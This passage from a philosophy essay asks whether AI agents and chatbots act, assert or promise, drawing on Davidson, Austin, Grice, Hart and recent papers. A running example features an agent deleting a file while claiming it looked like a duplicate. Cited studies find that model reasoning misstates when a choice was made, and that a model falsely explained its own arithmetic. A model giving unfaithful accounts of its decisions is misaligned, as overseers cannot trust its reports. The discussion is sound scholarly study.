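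The model's reasoning is also a poor guide to when it settled on a choice. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text announced a choice, the preference nearly always settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier. So the agent in (a) may already have settled on deleting accounts.csv when it wrote that the file looked like a duplicate.

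Changing the model's internal activity had much less effect than changing its text. When Okcu and colleagues pushed this activity in a direction associated with a particular move, the model switched to that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than with a random direction. Replacing the activity for the last twelve or so tokens of reasoning worked at most 20.8% of the time. They point out that this doesn't show that the activity plays no part in the choice, because other changes might work better. They also warn that they use words like "belief" only for what they measured, not as evidence of intentionality.

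### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models are not morally responsible for their outputs. He holds that responsibility requires an agent who can make commitments, regard its actions as its own, and have thoughts that mean something to it. He thinks language models are like a thermometer, which can show 22°C without thinking that it is 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake. He argues that drawing tokens at random makes the output unpredictable without making the model its author, and that writing out reasoning first only produces more tokens in the same way.

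He is right that a random draw is not a choice, but a system that uses random draws may still choose. As Keshet mentions, developers can make the software take the most probable token every time. This would remove the randomness without making the model any more or less able to choose. If the agent in (a) chose to delete the file, the choice lay in whatever made it likely to write `accounts.csv`, not in the random draw.

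Keshet's argument depends on whether models have thoughts of their own and respond to reasons. He argues that they don't, partly because training only teaches them statistical patterns in text, and he states that models don't sample during training. They don't in the first stage, but DeepSeek's R1 later learnt from rewards for answers it had generated itself. We therefore can't infer what a model lacks just from the first stage of its training, though R1's later training doesn't prove that it understands anything.

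Functionalists think that any system with the right causal organisation has a mind. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not show that a system's states mean anything to it. That is plausible, but functionalists usually also care about what happens between the inputs and outputs. He also claims that models respond to statistical correlations and not to reasons, but a system might respond to reasons by using what it has learnt from correlations. To find out whether a system does this, we would have to see whether its choices change when the reasons change.

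Keshet's conclusion concerns responsibility, which requires more than action. A baby who pulls her brother's hair is acting, though she isn't morally responsible for it. Even if Keshet is right about everything else, the planned deletion could still be an action in the same sense as the baby's hair-pulling.

### Ties between equal reasons

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, look for agency in how people choose when their reasons don't settle what to do. They take an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who imagines someone with equally good reasons to become a trapeze artist and to become a philosopher. Tossing a coin seems a poor way to settle such an important matter. Chang thinks the person could instead make something her reason by an act of will. For example, she might commit herself to her secret love of sequins and join the circus because of it.

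Swanepoel and Corks compare this with how groups of neural networks that classify images break ties. Suppose equal numbers of networks vote "dog" and "cat" for a photograph. The system can pick the animal that was more common in its training data, pick the one with the higher total confidence across the networks, take the lowest-numbered network's answer, or choose at random. None of these methods involves making something a reason by willing it. By contrast, a manager with two equally good applicants might decide that one applicant's membership of a debating club is her reason to hire him.

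An image classifier is a poor test case because few people think it acts. A language model asked to choose between the applicants could write that the debating club was its reason. We would need to know whether it had committed itself to that reason or had made the choice in some other way and produced a plausible explanation, but we can ask the same about the manager.

More importantly, people often act without willing a reason. Swanepoel and Corks accept that it is fine to pick arbitrarily between chicken and fish on a flight. A passenger who picks the chicken arbitrarily still acts, so the ability to will a reason can't be necessary for every action. The agent in (a) could delete a file on purpose without it. Swanepoel and Corks present this ability as only one mark of agency, and it may mark the kind that lets people decide what sort of person to become.

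### Transcripts and chimpanzees

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warn against taking apparent intentions in transcripts at face value. They compare research into whether AI systems scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals of their own, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. They argue that the earlier researchers credited apes with too many human traits, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing.

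A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She might have been inventing a name for the swan, or she might just have signed once for the water and once for the bird. In 1979 Herbert Terrace and colleagues studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs copied what his teachers had just signed, a detail that anecdotes about signing chimpanzees had left out.

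Language models make the problem worse, because they have learnt from text that people wrote while planning, hesitating and explaining themselves. If the agent in (a) writes "I want to free some space", it may be reproducing the way people write about such tasks. But Summerfield and colleagues' warning is about evidence and doesn't imply that models have no intentions. Terrace discovered what Nim was doing by comparing Nim's signs with those of Nim's teachers. Okcu and colleagues made a similar check by comparing the effect of a suggestion with that of a neutral sentence.

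Wong argues that to decide whether a system is an agent, we need to consider both its behaviour and its internal structure. If we looked only at behaviour, we would find agents everywhere, since people readily see even moving shapes as agents. But judging by structure alone might exclude systems just because they aren't built like us. Wong thinks that if a system behaved like an agent but its structure couldn't plausibly support agency, we should withdraw the claim that it acts.

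When Wong applied this method to ChatGPT, he was doubtful partly because it did poorly on puzzles that test abstract reasoning, such as those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. That evidence is now out of date, because later models, starting with OpenAI's o3 in late 2024, did far better on the original puzzles than the systems he discussed. He was also doubtful because we don't understand how training produces the abilities we observe in these systems, and high scores don't give us that understanding.

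His method also helps with the four deletions. The tool call is the same line in all of them, so we can't distinguish them by looking at it. We could tell from a log that the chatbot in (c) was answering a question and that (d) involved no model. To distinguish (a) from (b), we would also need to check the model's scores, or rerun the model many times and see which file it usually deletes.

### Degrees and profiles of agency

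Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask simply whether an AI system is an agent. Longin argues that Davidson's theory excludes every AI system, while the conditions proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues include them all. He thinks AI systems meet these conditions because each is distinct from its surroundings, uses computing resources to affect them, and pursues a goal its programmers gave it. But Barandiaran and colleagues think an agent's norm must come from its own need to keep itself going, and a goal supplied by programmers doesn't. Their biological account is therefore much more restrictive than Longin suggests.

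Longin proposes a scale between these extremes. As an intermediate level, he suggests a basic ability to track what others are aiming at and where they last saw an object, without a full concept of belief. A young child might use this ability to predict that someone will look for a toy in the wrong place. Though useful for measuring social understanding, this is a strange measure of agency, because a spider could cross a table, and the agent in (a) could free disk space, without predicting where anyone will look.

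Dung replaces the single scale with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: how far a system seeks out certain states and maintains them when something interferes.
- Autonomy: how far it can start behaving without someone prompting it, and learn for itself.
- Efficacy: how far it can affect the world without someone else's help.
- Planning: how far ahead it can make connected decisions.
- Intentionality: whether it acts for reasons, in the demanding sense that Dung defends against Butlin.

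One system may rank above another on one dimension and below it on another. Dung thinks every agent needs at least some goal-directedness. A robot that chose all its movements at random might start moving and knock things over without help, but it would not be an agent. A pocket calculator isn't one either, because it doesn't seek out or maintain any state. Dung judged that language models producing only text lacked efficacy because a person had to act on what they wrote, but a model that can delete files has at least some.

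Chai and Railton take a similar view in *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026). They list seven capacities: representing the world, pursuing goals, forming expectations about the value of different behaviours, deciding, planning and monitoring oneself, learning from results, and doing all this fairly independently. They count even a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner as agents, though with low profiles on these capacities, but not a grain of sand carried by the current.

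Chai and Railton report that most modern AI agents have components for reasoning, planning, memory and using tools. Companies already use agents that write code or operate computers, while robots still struggle with perception and movement. People mostly set the agents' ultimate goals, and the agents form subgoals and plans for reaching them. Chai and Railton think it is still unclear how far systems built on language models can get towards genuine logical reasoning, or reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances. They also think these systems lack a unified self, but don't treat that as a reason to deny that the systems are agents.

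Profiles are more informative than a yes or no about whether a system is an agent, and they let people who disagree about the word "agent" agree about what a system can do. But Wong distinguishes the question of what a system is like from the question of whether a particular output was its action, and profiles answer only the first. The same system, with the same profile, could be the agent in both (a) and (b), even though it meant to delete accounts.csv in one case and a different file in the other. A chatbot with that profile could also have deleted the file in (c) while only trying to answer a question.

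## When a chatbot produces a sentence, does it assert or promise anything?

Most AI outputs are sentences that no software executes. If producing them is an action, it is presumably an act of telling, asking or promising. Philosophers call these speech acts, and the standard analysis of them comes from J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Suppose a clerk says to a customer, "You are due a refund of £40." She utters a meaningful sentence, which Austin calls a locutionary act. In uttering it, she asserts that the shop owes the customer money, which is an illocutionary act. By uttering it, she may also calm the customer down, which is a perlocutionary act. Philosophers mostly argue about whether chatbots perform illocutionary acts, since a sentence on a screen can calm a reader down even if nobody has asserted anything.

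*The Polite Liar* (2025) applies Austin's scheme to language models. On its analysis, a model that writes "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar performs all three acts, including an assertion that claims knowledge. The sentence looks like an assertion, but someone could train a parrot to say the same words, so the words alone don't show that the model is asserting anything.

The clerk may also be making a promise. Her assertion is correct or incorrect depending on what the shop already owes. But if she says "We'll send you £40 by Friday", she creates an obligation, and the shop may owe the money even if its policy gave the customer nothing. Rawls held that promising exists only within a practice, so it is one of the best examples for the claim about kinds. Whether asserting also exists only within a practice depends on what assertion is.

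### Two accounts of assertion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes descriptive accounts of assertion, on which a speaker does something such as expressing a belief, from normative accounts, which treat norms as essential to it. The most influential source for the descriptive kind is Paul Grice's article "Meaning" (1957). Applied to the clerk, Grice's conditions are that she intends:

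1. the customer to believe that a refund is due,
2. the customer to recognise that the clerk intends this, and
3. the customer to believe it partly because she recognises this.

A clerk who leaves the accounts open on the counter, hoping the customer will glance at them, meets only the first condition. The clerk has let the customer find out about the refund but hasn't told her about it. A liar can meet all three conditions, so asserting something doesn't require believing it. Many philosophers think it does require being able to have beliefs.

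On the commitment account, which Brandom developed from an idea of Charles Peirce's, to assert something is to take responsibility for it. The clerk now has to give her reasons if the customer asks, answer reasonable challenges, and withdraw the claim if it proves false. These obligations make her statement an assertion, whatever she wanted the customer to think.

The commitment account makes assertion depend on rules, since the obligations come from a practice. Grice's account doesn't obviously do so. If one of two castaways with no common language points at a cave and growls to warn the other about a bear, and the other understands, they seem to meet Grice's conditions without any rule for growling. So if Grice is right, assertion supports the claim about kinds less well than promising does.

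### Does the sentence mean anything?

A person can produce a meaningful sentence without asserting it. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) mention someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. So even if a chatbot's sentence is meaningful, the chatbot may not be asserting anything.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the sentence has no meaning at all. They rely on two premises:

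- An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and beliefs.
- Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye defend the premise about intentions with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something in the window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would judge that Sita said something false, and they conclude that her intention must have settled which kind of bat she was talking about. They argue more generally that any string of marks could belong to countless possible languages, and that something about the speaker has to connect it to one of them. On their view, it is enough that one of the speaker's concepts, such as Sita's concept of the animal, explains why she uses the word,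 even if she doesn't think about conventions.

To support the premise about models, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that software splits text into tokens by how often strings occur, not by what they mean. Training then rewards only the prediction of further tokens, and the same type of network can process proteins or brain scans. In their view, the refund sentence is like English words that an ant happens to trace in the sand, and the customer understands it because she in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result "ersatz" meaning and accept that people can gain knowledge from it.

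One of their arguments about models is weak. They claim that a model encodes "bat" the same way whether the text is about animals or cricket, but that is true only at the start of processing. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that the network then computes a representation of each token in its context, so "racket" is represented differently near "tennis" and "serve" than near "din" and "banging".

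Another of their arguments is harder to answer. Imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but wildly different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistical patterns. A model trained on those texts would presumably end up identical to one trained on ours, which suggests that meaning makes no difference to it. But something similar can happen to people. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different chemical looks, tastes and behaves like water. Someone there might be just like one of us on the inside, yet her word "water" would refer to the other chemical. We don't conclude that her word is meaningless. (The comparison isn't perfect, because a person would soon notice if her neighbours used "bat" for bread.)

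### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić present the dispute as three claims that can't all be true: chatbots' outputs are meaningful, outputs are meaningful only if their producer has communicative intentions, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the outputs are meaningful, while Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires communicative intentions, even when people speak.

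1. Which word a speaker produces depends on which item her language system selects from its vocabulary, and on that item's history, not on which word she intended.
2. A word carries its conventional meaning whenever a speaker or system produces it in this way.
3. Linguistic rules settle what context-dependent words such as "she" refer to.
4. Language models acquire vocabulary from text with the right history, and select from it when they write.
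5. So their sentences have their ordinary meanings.

The best evidence for the first two steps comes from slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae says "rats" by mistake. Her answer is false and she loses the point, but it would be meaningless if her intention had to supply the meaning of "rats". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that she still intended to speak English, and that a model doesn't intend even this. But Stone and Stojnić can explain both the slip and Sita's case by selection, since Sita selected the word for the animal. The specific intention explains only Sita's case.

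Stone and Stojnić's claim about context is more doubtful. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if she was joining in. They hold that a linguistic rule fixes the reference once we know how the two halves of the sentence are connected. But something has to determine that connection, and the speaker's intention is an obvious candidate.

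The refund sentence is easier, because "you" can hardly refer to anyone but the customer. If Stone and Stojnić are right, the sentence is false when she has complained a day too late. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to say that it is false only on the reading she gives it. The view that the sentence has a meaning seems more plausible, but that view doesn't imply that the chatbot told her anything. Stone and Stojnić explicitly leave that question open.

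### Should we rethink what assertion is?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever would deny that chatbots lack communicative intentions. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) they suggest that existing theories of meaning and assertion may fit only humans, and recommend "anthropocentric abstraction", which means removing from a theory whatever is peculiar to human speakers. According to Stone and Stojnić, Cappelen and Dever's later work defends the "Whole Hog Thesis", the view that ChatGPT has beliefs and desires and makes assertions much as people do.

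The argument has three main premises. First, people make good sense of chatbots by treating them as believing and asserting things. Second, these interpretations are reliable enough that we shouldn't dismiss them lightly. Third, when a theory of assertion conflicts with them, the conflict may come from features that human speakers just happen to have. So we should revise the theory before concluding that chatbots don't assert.

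Cappelen and Dever have a point about method, since studying only people could easily lead us to mistake a human peculiarity for a necessary condition. But we can also make good sense of a chess program by supposing that it wants to protect its queen, and this doesn't show that it wants anything. Williams and Bayne add that someone would have to produce the revised theory and show that it is better than existing ones, which Cappelen and Dever haven't done. Stone and Stojnić likewise complain that Cappelen and Dever don't explain what a communicative intention would be in ChatGPT's case.

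Cappelen and Dever's proposal about names shows how difficult the details are. They suggest that a name used by a system can refer to the dominant causal source of the information associated with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that when a chatbot tells a customer called Muhammad his credit score, the name might then refer to a famous boxer. Cappelen and Dever could appeal to the conversation as well as the training data, but that would be a different theory.

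### Can a chatbot have the intentions that speaking requires?

In a 2024 article whose title describes speech acts as beyond language models "for now", the philosopher Reto Gubelmann argues from a Kantian view of agency. His reasoning is roughly that:

1. using language is, apart from marginal cases, a way of acting;
2. acting requires intentions;
3. only an autonomous organism, which sets its own goals, can have intentions; and
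4. language models are mechanisms whose goals come from outside.

So language models perform no speech acts, and a chatbot that produces the refund sentence isn't speaking to the customer. Gubelmann adds "for now" because he thinks these networks may be a small first step towards non-biological organisms that could one day act.

The argument depends on the claim that only organisms have intentions. A shop gives its clerk goals, as it does its chatbot, but the clerk adopts them for ends of her own, such as earning a living. A chatbot has no such ends, at least on the biological view of agency that Barandiaran and colleagues defend. That may explain why the refund doesn't matter to the chatbot, but it doesn't yet explain why the chatbot couldn't aim to make the customer believe something, just as the agent that deletes a file might aim to free space.

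We might instead look for evidence of the states that assertion requires, such as belief. Williams and Bayne report a study in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that patterns inside two language models tracked whether a statement was true. When they shifted these patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true statements as false. So the models had something a little like beliefs.

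There is less evidence that models have the intentions about other minds that Grice requires. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues that models cannot understand causal relations, and therefore cannot understand minds or perform speech acts. Williams and Bayne reach a milder conclusion from tests up to 2024, in which models' reasoning about other people's beliefs was brittle. They also point out that adults often talk without working out what their listeners believe. If so, Grice's conditions may exclude much human conversation too.

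### What does a chatbot lose by being wrong?

The commitment account focuses on the chatbot's place among other speakers rather than its intentions. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system can assert only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. Models trained only to predict text don't meet the first requirement. Models further trained to give correct or well-supported answers may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think these models still can't be sanctioned.

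As Williams and Bayne explain, this kind of sanction is a loss of credibility, and it involves three things:

- Others keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to their doing so.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn doubt that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot itself, although customers can learn that a shop's chatbot is unreliable, and training can make a model sensitive to people's assessments. They think a chatbot would probably have to be conscious or care about something for the loss to be bad for it, and they see little reason to believe that current systems are conscious or care about anything.

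Their example is a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to correction, but it seems odd to say that they have punished it or that it asserts that the room is at 20°C. This is a good reason to think that responding to correction is not enough for assertion. It is less clear that assertion requires an interest in being believed, because the thermometer also can't explain a reading, answer an objection or withdraw a claim. A chatbot can do something like all of these.

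The chatbot's lack of interests seems to matter more for promising. A clerk who promises a refund and doesn't arrange it has wronged the customer, who can blame her and demand that she put it right. A chatbot with access to the payment system might send the promised £40, but if it didn't, the customer could demand the money only from the shop, because the chatbot has none. Fenoglio's view that people keep score of models' outputs while the models keep no score fits this case fairly well.

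Williams and Bayne propose a compromise on which chatbots are "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today may only partly understand what she is saying, and her reputation for honesty hardly matters to her, but she is doing something on the way to asserting that she went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots likewise have some of the abilities that assertion involves, though not the same ones as toddlers. Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, resist this kind of view because they doubt that speech acts come in degrees. But the ability to assert could develop gradually, as the ability to walk does, even if each assertion is all or nothing. The compromise is therefore plausible as a description of the chatbot, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot has told the customer about a refund.

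### Does the chatbot speak for the shop?

Perhaps the shop has told her through the chatbot. Philip Nickel describes a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. She says the words, but Nickel holds that the father is making the request. In Green and Michel's example, a police department endorses in advance whatever its system writes when it issues traffic fines.

This fits a shop's chatbot quite well. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot, according to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), had credited the clinic's two directors with specialist titles they didn't hold. The judgment was not yet final. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, consistent with a Canadian decision of 2024. The law can hold a company responsible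 for what its chatbot produces without deciding whether the chatbot asserts or promises anything, just as it can hold a shop responsible for a printed notice.

The proposal works better with the commitment account than with Grice's. Nobody at the shop intended this customer to believe that she was due £40, or even knew that she had asked. But by putting a chatbot on its website to answer such questions, the shop may have committed itself to the answers. It is a bit like signing a blank cheque. If that is right, it also answers a question Cousens raises in *Large Language Models in Large Language Games*, which is whether a promise in an email is really a promise if a language model may have written it. An email from the shop can commit the shop no matter who or what wrote it.

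Williams and Bayne report that Butlin and Viebahn see a difficulty here. If the chatbot is like someone reading out a script, only the shop asserts anything, but nobody at the shop wrote the script. If it is like a spokesperson who decides how to put the shop's position, it makes its own assertions about what the shop thinks, and we need to explain how it can. The comparison with a blank cheque avoids this difficulty for the shop, because someone who signs a blank cheque can be bound by a figure she didn't choose. But it doesn't help with a general-purpose chatbot explaining photosynthesis to a student, because the chatbot's developer has not obviously endorsed every answer, and there may be nobody else for it to speak for.

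Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks that treating chatbots as proxies leaves gaps in responsibility, and that we must either accept that chatbots don't speak or broaden our notion of responsibility to include them. But a sentence for which nobody has taken responsibility is not very strange. A student who reads an unsigned note about photosynthesis on a library desk can check it without first deciding whom to blame if it is wrong.

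### Are users only pretending?

 

The philosopher Fintan Mallory argued in 2023 that conversations with chatbots are a kind of make-believe. Children can treat a cardboard box as a fire engine without believing that it puts out fires. Similarly, on Mallory's view, users treat the chatbot as a character who asserts things, though it doesn't literally assert anything. The customer who reads the refund sentence is, on this view, pretending that somebody has told her about her £40.

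Williams and Bayne object that this view makes a chatbot merely a more effective prop than a calculator, when it also seems closer in substance to a human speaker. Another problem is that the customer may plan to spend the £40, and she wouldn't accept the excuse that it was only a game. Mallory can reply that people often learn real facts by pretending, as when someone finds a town by looking for the "toe" of Italy. That explains how the customer could learn from the chatbot, but not why she is entitled to complain to the shop. Make-believe may describe how people talk to a companion chatbot better than it describes how they deal with a shop's chatbot.

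### A chess program's move

Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot's sentences with the moves of a chess program. When a program playing White outputs "Nf3", White's knight moves to f3, and the move is as legal as if a person had made it. If the program delivers checkmate, its opponent loses, whether or not the program has intentions.

The move counts because the players have agreed to treat the program's output as White's move. If they agreed instead to number the legal moves and roll a die, the move the die selected would count too, but nobody would think the die had played chess. So a rule of the form "X counts as Y" can apply to something that isn't an action of whatever produced it. The rule gives an event a further description, but doesn't make it an action if it wasn't one already. Similarly, other drivers might take an arm that rises in a spasm as a signal.

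A shop could adopt a similar rule, under which any sentence its chatbot produces counts as a statement by the shop. The refund sentence would then have a definite status whether or not the chatbot had done anything. But a chess move only changes the position on the board, whereas an assertion or a promise commits someone to defending a claim or doing something. A chess move can therefore count as a move whatever produced it, but a promise requires someone who can owe the £40.

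The comparison doesn't show that chess programs or chatbots never act. A program that searches through possible replies and picks the strongest is much more plausibly doing something than a die is, but this is because of how it selects the move, not because of the rule that makes the move count. Similarly, a chatbot that can't promise or assert might still be doing something when it answers a customer, as a toddler is when she says "zoo!"

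## Does calling something an action mean that someone answers for it?

A shop may have to honour a sentence that its chatbot produced, even if the chatbot asserted nothing. Some philosophers have also explained action in terms of responsibility. According to ascriptivism, to say that someone did something is primarily to hold that person responsible, not to describe an event. If ascriptivists are right, asking whether an AI system deleted a file is much like asking who should take the blame for the loss, and we don't need to look inside the system for goals or beliefs.

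### Hart on "he did it"

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed this view in "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights" (1949). Suppose we see Smith strike a woman, and we say "Smith hit her." We then learn that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, that she was about to attack him with a hammer, that a bully forced him to hit her, or that he is mad. Hart thinks we would withdraw or at least qualify our statement in each case, although we still accept everything we saw. He infers that the statement was a judgement of liability, not just a description of what we saw, and that the facts supported this judgement until we learnt more. On his view, we mainly say "I did it" to admit liability and "he did it" to accuse someone or hold him responsible.

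Hart took his model from the law. A student learns that a valid contract in English law needs at least two parties, an offer, an acceptance and consideration (something given in return). But a contract can meet all these conditions and still fail, for instance because one side lied to the other, so the student also has to learn the exceptions that can follow the word "unless". Hart calls such concepts "defeasible", a word lawyers used for an interest in property that lasts unless certain events end it. He thinks action is a defeasible concept too. If so, there is no set of necessary and sufficient conditions of action for philosophers to find.

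But Hart's excuses don't all work the same way. If the woman walked into the hammer, we may well deny that Smith did anything to her. If he hit her in self-defence, however, he still hit her, and that is why he needs a justification. We would withdraw the accusation but not the statement that he hit her, which suggests that the two are different.

Hart also admits that verbs of action have an important descriptive use, especially in the present and future tenses. That makes his view more modest, but it would be strange if "Smith will walk to work", said on Monday, described something and "Smith walked to work", said on Tuesday, did something quite different.

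### Geach's two objections

Geach (1960) named the view and attacked it in *Ascriptivism*. He objects that for hundreds of the things we do on purpose, it would be "absurdly solemn" to talk of blame or excuses. When a neighbour mentions that someone has gone for a walk, the neighbour is neither blaming nor excusing that person. Hart's example of hitting a woman is misleading because people do get blamed for that kind of act.

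Geach adds a story to show that people can hold someone responsible without thinking he acted voluntarily. In a community where even accidental killing carried the death penalty, a man fell out of a coconut palm onto someone below, whose neck broke. The victim's brother wanted the man put to death. The chief told the culprit to stand under the tree and the brother to climb up, fall off and break the culprit's neck. The brother declined. He may still have thought the culprit deserved to die, but he clearly understood the difference between falling on someone on purpose and falling by accident.

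Geach's other objection concerns what happens when we say that someone did something without asserting it. Consider this argument:

1. If Smith hit her, he owes her an apology.
2. Smith hit her.
3. So he owes her an apology.

Someone who asserts only the first line has not accused Smith, since they may think he is innocent. But "Smith hit her" must mean the same in both lines, or the argument would fail by using the same words in two senses. So the meaning of "Smith hit her" can't be its use to accuse him. Geach makes this point about "true" and "bad", which other philosophers had explained as tools for confirming and condemning, and extends it to "intentional" and "done on purpose".

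He himself thinks that when we say someone did something on purpose, we are describing its cause. He means that the person knowingly caused the movement, not that an inner feeling came first and the movement followed. He admits that he has no adequate account of this sort of causation by a person.

Hart accepted the criticism and left the essay out of his collection *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), citing Geach and another critic, George Pitcher. In an interview twenty years later, he still thought the essay contained some useful and true things but considered its central claim a mistake.

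### Did Hart give up too soon?

Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, argues that Hart retracted the essay for the wrong reason. He separates two claims that Hart had run together. One is that we can't explain the meaning of "he did it" by listing necessary and sufficient conditions. The other is that people who say "he did it" are typically ascribing responsibility. Geach's argument about "if" shows that we can't infer the claim about meaning from the claim about what people do with the words. But Duarte d'Almeida thinks Hart never needed this inference, because Hart based the claim about meaning on defeasibility. Hart had argued that "contract" is defeasible without suggesting that judges do anything special by uttering the word.

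Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, reports that even Hart's critics have generally liked the idea of defeasibility. He thinks the claim that ascribing an act implies responsibility is less mistaken than some of them supposed.

Duarte d'Almeida seems right about the structure of Hart's argument, but the claim he defends has little to do with responsibility. Plenty of descriptive words are defeasible. A berry is poisonous if people who eat it fall ill, unless they were allergic to it, ate far too many, or were already ill. We could probably never list every exception, but calling a berry poisonous still describes it. So action could be defeasible even if it had no special connection with blame. Duarte d'Almeida also sets aside Geach's objection about ordinary acts, which more than a dozen other critics have pressed, and the stroll remains a good counterexample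 to ascriptivism.

### What "responsible" can mean

One of those critics, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, argued in "Action and Responsibility" (1965) that we can mean several different things when we call someone responsible. Suppose Rosa opens a window at a friend's house and the draught knocks over a vase. The draught is responsible for the breakage in the sense that it caused the vase to break. Rosa is responsible for opening the window in the sense that she opened it. She may not be at fault if she had no reason to expect a draught. But if she had agreed to pay for anything that broke during her stay, she is liable for the vase anyway.

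This gives Hart's defenders a reply to Geach. The stroller isn't at fault or liable for anything, but she is responsible for her walk in the sense that she took it. However, this reply makes ascriptivism nearly empty, because if being responsible for a walk just means having gone for one, responsibility can't explain what makes the walk an action. If responsibility instead means fault or liability, the explanation is false of most walks.

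Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, suggests a sense between these two, which he calls basic responsibility. It is the ability to explain oneself as a rational being, by giving either a justification or an excuse. He distinguishes it from consequential responsibility, which is roughly having to bear the consequences of what one did. Following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, he thinks Hart and Feinberg paid too much attention to blame. When we ask "Why did you do that?", we often just want to understand. We can casually ask this about a walk, and it is close to the question Anscombe used to identify intentional action.

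Even so, Gardner doesn't think a person can answer in this way for everything she does. He describes a man who has checked twenty times that his door is locked and keeps going back, and a woman who wears a disguise in the street because she is convinced that security cameras are following her. Gardner thinks these are undoubtedly their actions, but that neither person is basically responsible for them, because the only reasons they could give are imaginary.

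I'm less sure about the woman. If asked why she was wearing a disguise, she would say that the cameras were tracking her, and we could learn her aim from this answer even though it is false. But a baby who reaches for a ring can't give any answer. Gardner accepts that babies lack basic responsibility altogether, so if babies act, being able to answer for oneself isn't necessary for action.

An AI agent asked why it deleted a file may write that the file looked like a duplicate. But a fluent answer doesn't show that a system can answer for itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a fluent but false explanation of how it added two numbers.

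### Paprzycka on what we may expect

Paprzycka's (1997) dissertation, *Social Anatomy of Action*, offers a more careful version of the idea that action depends on responsibility. She takes the fundamental problem for Hart to be that the concept of action seems to come before the concept of responsibility, so she starts from what it is reasonable to expect of someone. On her view, something a person does or undergoes is an action if, under some description, it would be reasonable to expect it of that person.

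She means expecting something *of* someone, which differs from predicting it. We may predict that a colleague will be late while expecting her to be on time. Expecting a neighbour to mow our lawn would be unfair but reasonable in Paprzycka's sense, because he could do it. To test whether an expectation is reasonable, we imagine that the person is cooperative, relaxed and free of other demands, and consider whether he would then meet it. Such a person would raise his arm or keep it down, whichever we wanted. But he couldn't keep his leg still when a doctor tapped below his knee, so the knee jerk isn't an action.

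Paprzycka avoids circularity by counting our expectation that a man will raise his arm as met, at least at first sight, whenever the arm goes up, even in a spasm. If the expectation were met only when he raised his arm, and not when it merely rose, we would need to know what raising an arm is before we could apply the test. We can still tell a spasm from an action, because in a spasm the arm would also have gone up if we had expected him to keep it down.

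The account has advantages over Hart's. It covers the stroll, since the stroller would have stayed at home if we had needed her to. It also covers habits and slips, which often have no clear intention behind them. Paprzycka also argues that it excludes the cases that caused Davidson so much trouble, like that of the climber whose nerves loosen his grip. She points out that we sometimes act on other people's expectations rather than our own desires, as when a clerk fills in a form just because her manager wants it.

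But the account doesn't fit babies or spiders well. We can't get a baby of a few weeks to cooperate with our expectations, however relaxed she is, yet she holds up her arm against a weight. Paprzycka could reply that it would be reasonable to expect cooperation if the baby could understand us. But then we would be imagining a different baby, and we would have to decide which of the real baby's movements were under her control before we knew what the imaginary one could do.

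AI agents do much better on this test than babies. If the agent that planned to delete accounts.csv had been told to leave the file alone, it probably would have done so, whereas the Friday script would have deleted the file regardless of what anyone wanted. So we could have expected the agent to delete the file or not to delete it.

But a voice-controlled lamp also passes the test of what we may expect. It always goes on or stays off when we ask it to, yet we don't want to say that it acts. Perhaps the difference is that the clerk understands that someone expects something of her and can see when she has let them down, whereas the lamp just responds to sounds. That is plausible, but it brings back the question of whether AI systems can recognise a mistake as a mistake, which we can't settle with this test.

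### Agency for practical reasons

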